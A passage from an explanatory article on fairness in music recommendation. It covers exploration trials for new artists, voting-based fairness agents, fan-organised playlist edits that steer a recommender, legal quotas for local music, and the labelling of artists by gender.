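In the simulations, this did not lead users to worse creators in the long run, but it used two of each user's recommendations for a trial. On YouTube Music, where listeners' tastes differ and most songs already have a history, exploration reduced either engagement or diversity.

The number of listeners needed also grows quickly. A trial of 100 new artists needs at least 9,900, and more if listeners respond unpredictably. If people act on their real opinion 90% of the time, then by Jaoua and colleagues' formula, a trial needs 22 listeners per pair to have at least a 95% chance that the better creator comes out ahead, or about 218,000 listeners for 100 artists. A trial might be feasible for the new releases in one genre, but not for a whole catalogue.

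The method works best before habits have formed. When the researchers started their simulation with real film ratings, the method lost its advantage once they included about 5% of the rating history. With more history, it did worse than recommending popular films. For a large music service, it therefore makes more sense for introducing new artists or learning from new subscribers than for correcting existing inequalities.

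### Letting several aims vote

A service may want to help newcomers, women and local acts at once. Mostra, the system from Spotify's researchers, added a bonus for each aim to predicted satisfaction, which requires putting very different things on one scale. *Multi-Agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-Aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) instead borrows from social choice, the theory of voting, and gives each fairness aim its own software agent. The system chooses which agents take part in each list, then combines their preferences with the listener's predicted preferences.

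This invented example combines the rankings using a Borda count. First place in a ranking of four songs earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. The listener's ranking counts twice.

| Song | Listener (counted twice) | Agent for new artists | Agent for local acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

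Song C moves from third place to second because it does well on both aims. If local acts had already received their share of exposure that week, the system could leave out their agent. The totals would then be 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the songs would stay in the listener's original order.

This lets the system correct whichever shortfall is largest at the time without changing every list. But a Borda count uses only the order of preferences, so C still overtakes B even if the listener loves B and can't stand C. Someone also has to decide which aims get an agent and how many votes the listener has.

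Other researchers have used the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to turn votes into parliamentary seats. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a recipe app that used a version of it to divide its recommendations among categories in proportion to each user's interests. In a preliminary study with 32 people, participants rated the resulting recipes significantly higher than recommendations based on similarity alone.

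### What fans can do without the service

Fans can also influence a recommender by changing the data it learns from. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this with the Deezer model they had trained on Spotify playlists. In their simulation, a group of fans each added the same new song to one playlist.

The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal, because the model learns which songs tend to follow which. Small groups did best by putting the new song straight after the rarest song in each playlist. A rare song appears in few other playlists, so one fan's choice of what follows it has a lot of influence. Larger groups did better by putting the new song just before a very popular one, so that their playlists reinforced each other. When small groups put the song in a random or fixed position, it got almost no recommendations.

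When fans changed about 250 playlists, or 0.025% of the total, the best placement of the song led the model to recommend it for roughly 0.6% of test playlists. That is 25 times the song's share of the training playlists, and 40 times what a typical song in as many playlists gets. The paper gives the example of an artist whose income rises from $40 to $1,000, but that doesn't follow from the result, because the figure of 25 compares recommendations with the number of playlists the fans changed and doesn't measure how many more streams the artist would get.

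Listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations took the place of one that matched a song the playlist's owner had chosen. Other artists lost recommendations, but the losses were spread across songs at every level of popularity, and no artist was hurt much.

The method is open to abuse, as Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge. A star has more fans to organise than a newcomer, and one person with many accounts could use it without any fans. If many groups used it, they would compete for the same slots. The simulation had only one group, and the service did not try to stop it.

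### Legal duties to promote local music

Governments that want more exposure for local music can try to require it. In January 2024 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for EU rules on music streaming. Parliament wanted services to make their recommendation algorithms transparent and keep European works visible, and it proposed an indicator of diversity in genres and languages. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose such a law.

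Canada passed the Online Streaming Act in 2023. It allowed the broadcasting regulator to set conditions on how easily people can discover Canadian content, but not to require a specific algorithm. The regulator began by ordering large streaming services, in June 2024, to put 5% of their Canadian revenue towards supporting Canadian content. Several of them challenged the order in court.

A quota for recommendations would have to define local music. In Matrosova's data from Deezer, French artists had between 34% and 50% of labelled plays in France, depending on the definition, so a service could pass or fail a 40% quota without changing its recommendations. A service could also meet a quota by recommending a few local stars. A rule based on how many local artists reach a certain number of listeners might do more for new bands.

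### Choosing a target and labelling artists

Any method of sharing exposure more evenly needs a target, and people disagree about the target for good reasons. Calibration bases it on each listener's past listening. A legislature sets it under a quota, and the service's engineers usually set it under an equal-exposure rule. Some researchers combine the listener's own mix with one set by experts, but that leaves open which experts to use. Dinnissen and Bauer's interviews showed that musicians disagree too. One practical answer is to publish the target so that artists and listeners can at least argue about it.

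Fixes based on gender need gender labels, which are often missing for little-known artists. A system that moves up artists labelled as women will push an unlabelled woman down along with the men. Khan and colleagues included only solo artists in their category of music by women, to keep the labels clear, but a real service can't leave out bands. Asking artists to label themselves would be more accurate and more respectful than guessing, but some may not want a company to hold that information, and others might lie if the label brought more plays.

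Repairs based on popularity avoid this problem because the service already has the play counts. But they may not raise women's overall share. Where a few female stars account for much of that share, reducing the advantage of hits could lower it while helping many more individual women.

Popularity targets can be gamed too. If a service reserves slots for new artists, a label can release an established producer's music under a new name, and a company that supplies cheap background music can invent as many new artists as it needs. To prevent this, the service would have to check who is behind each name before giving it a slot.
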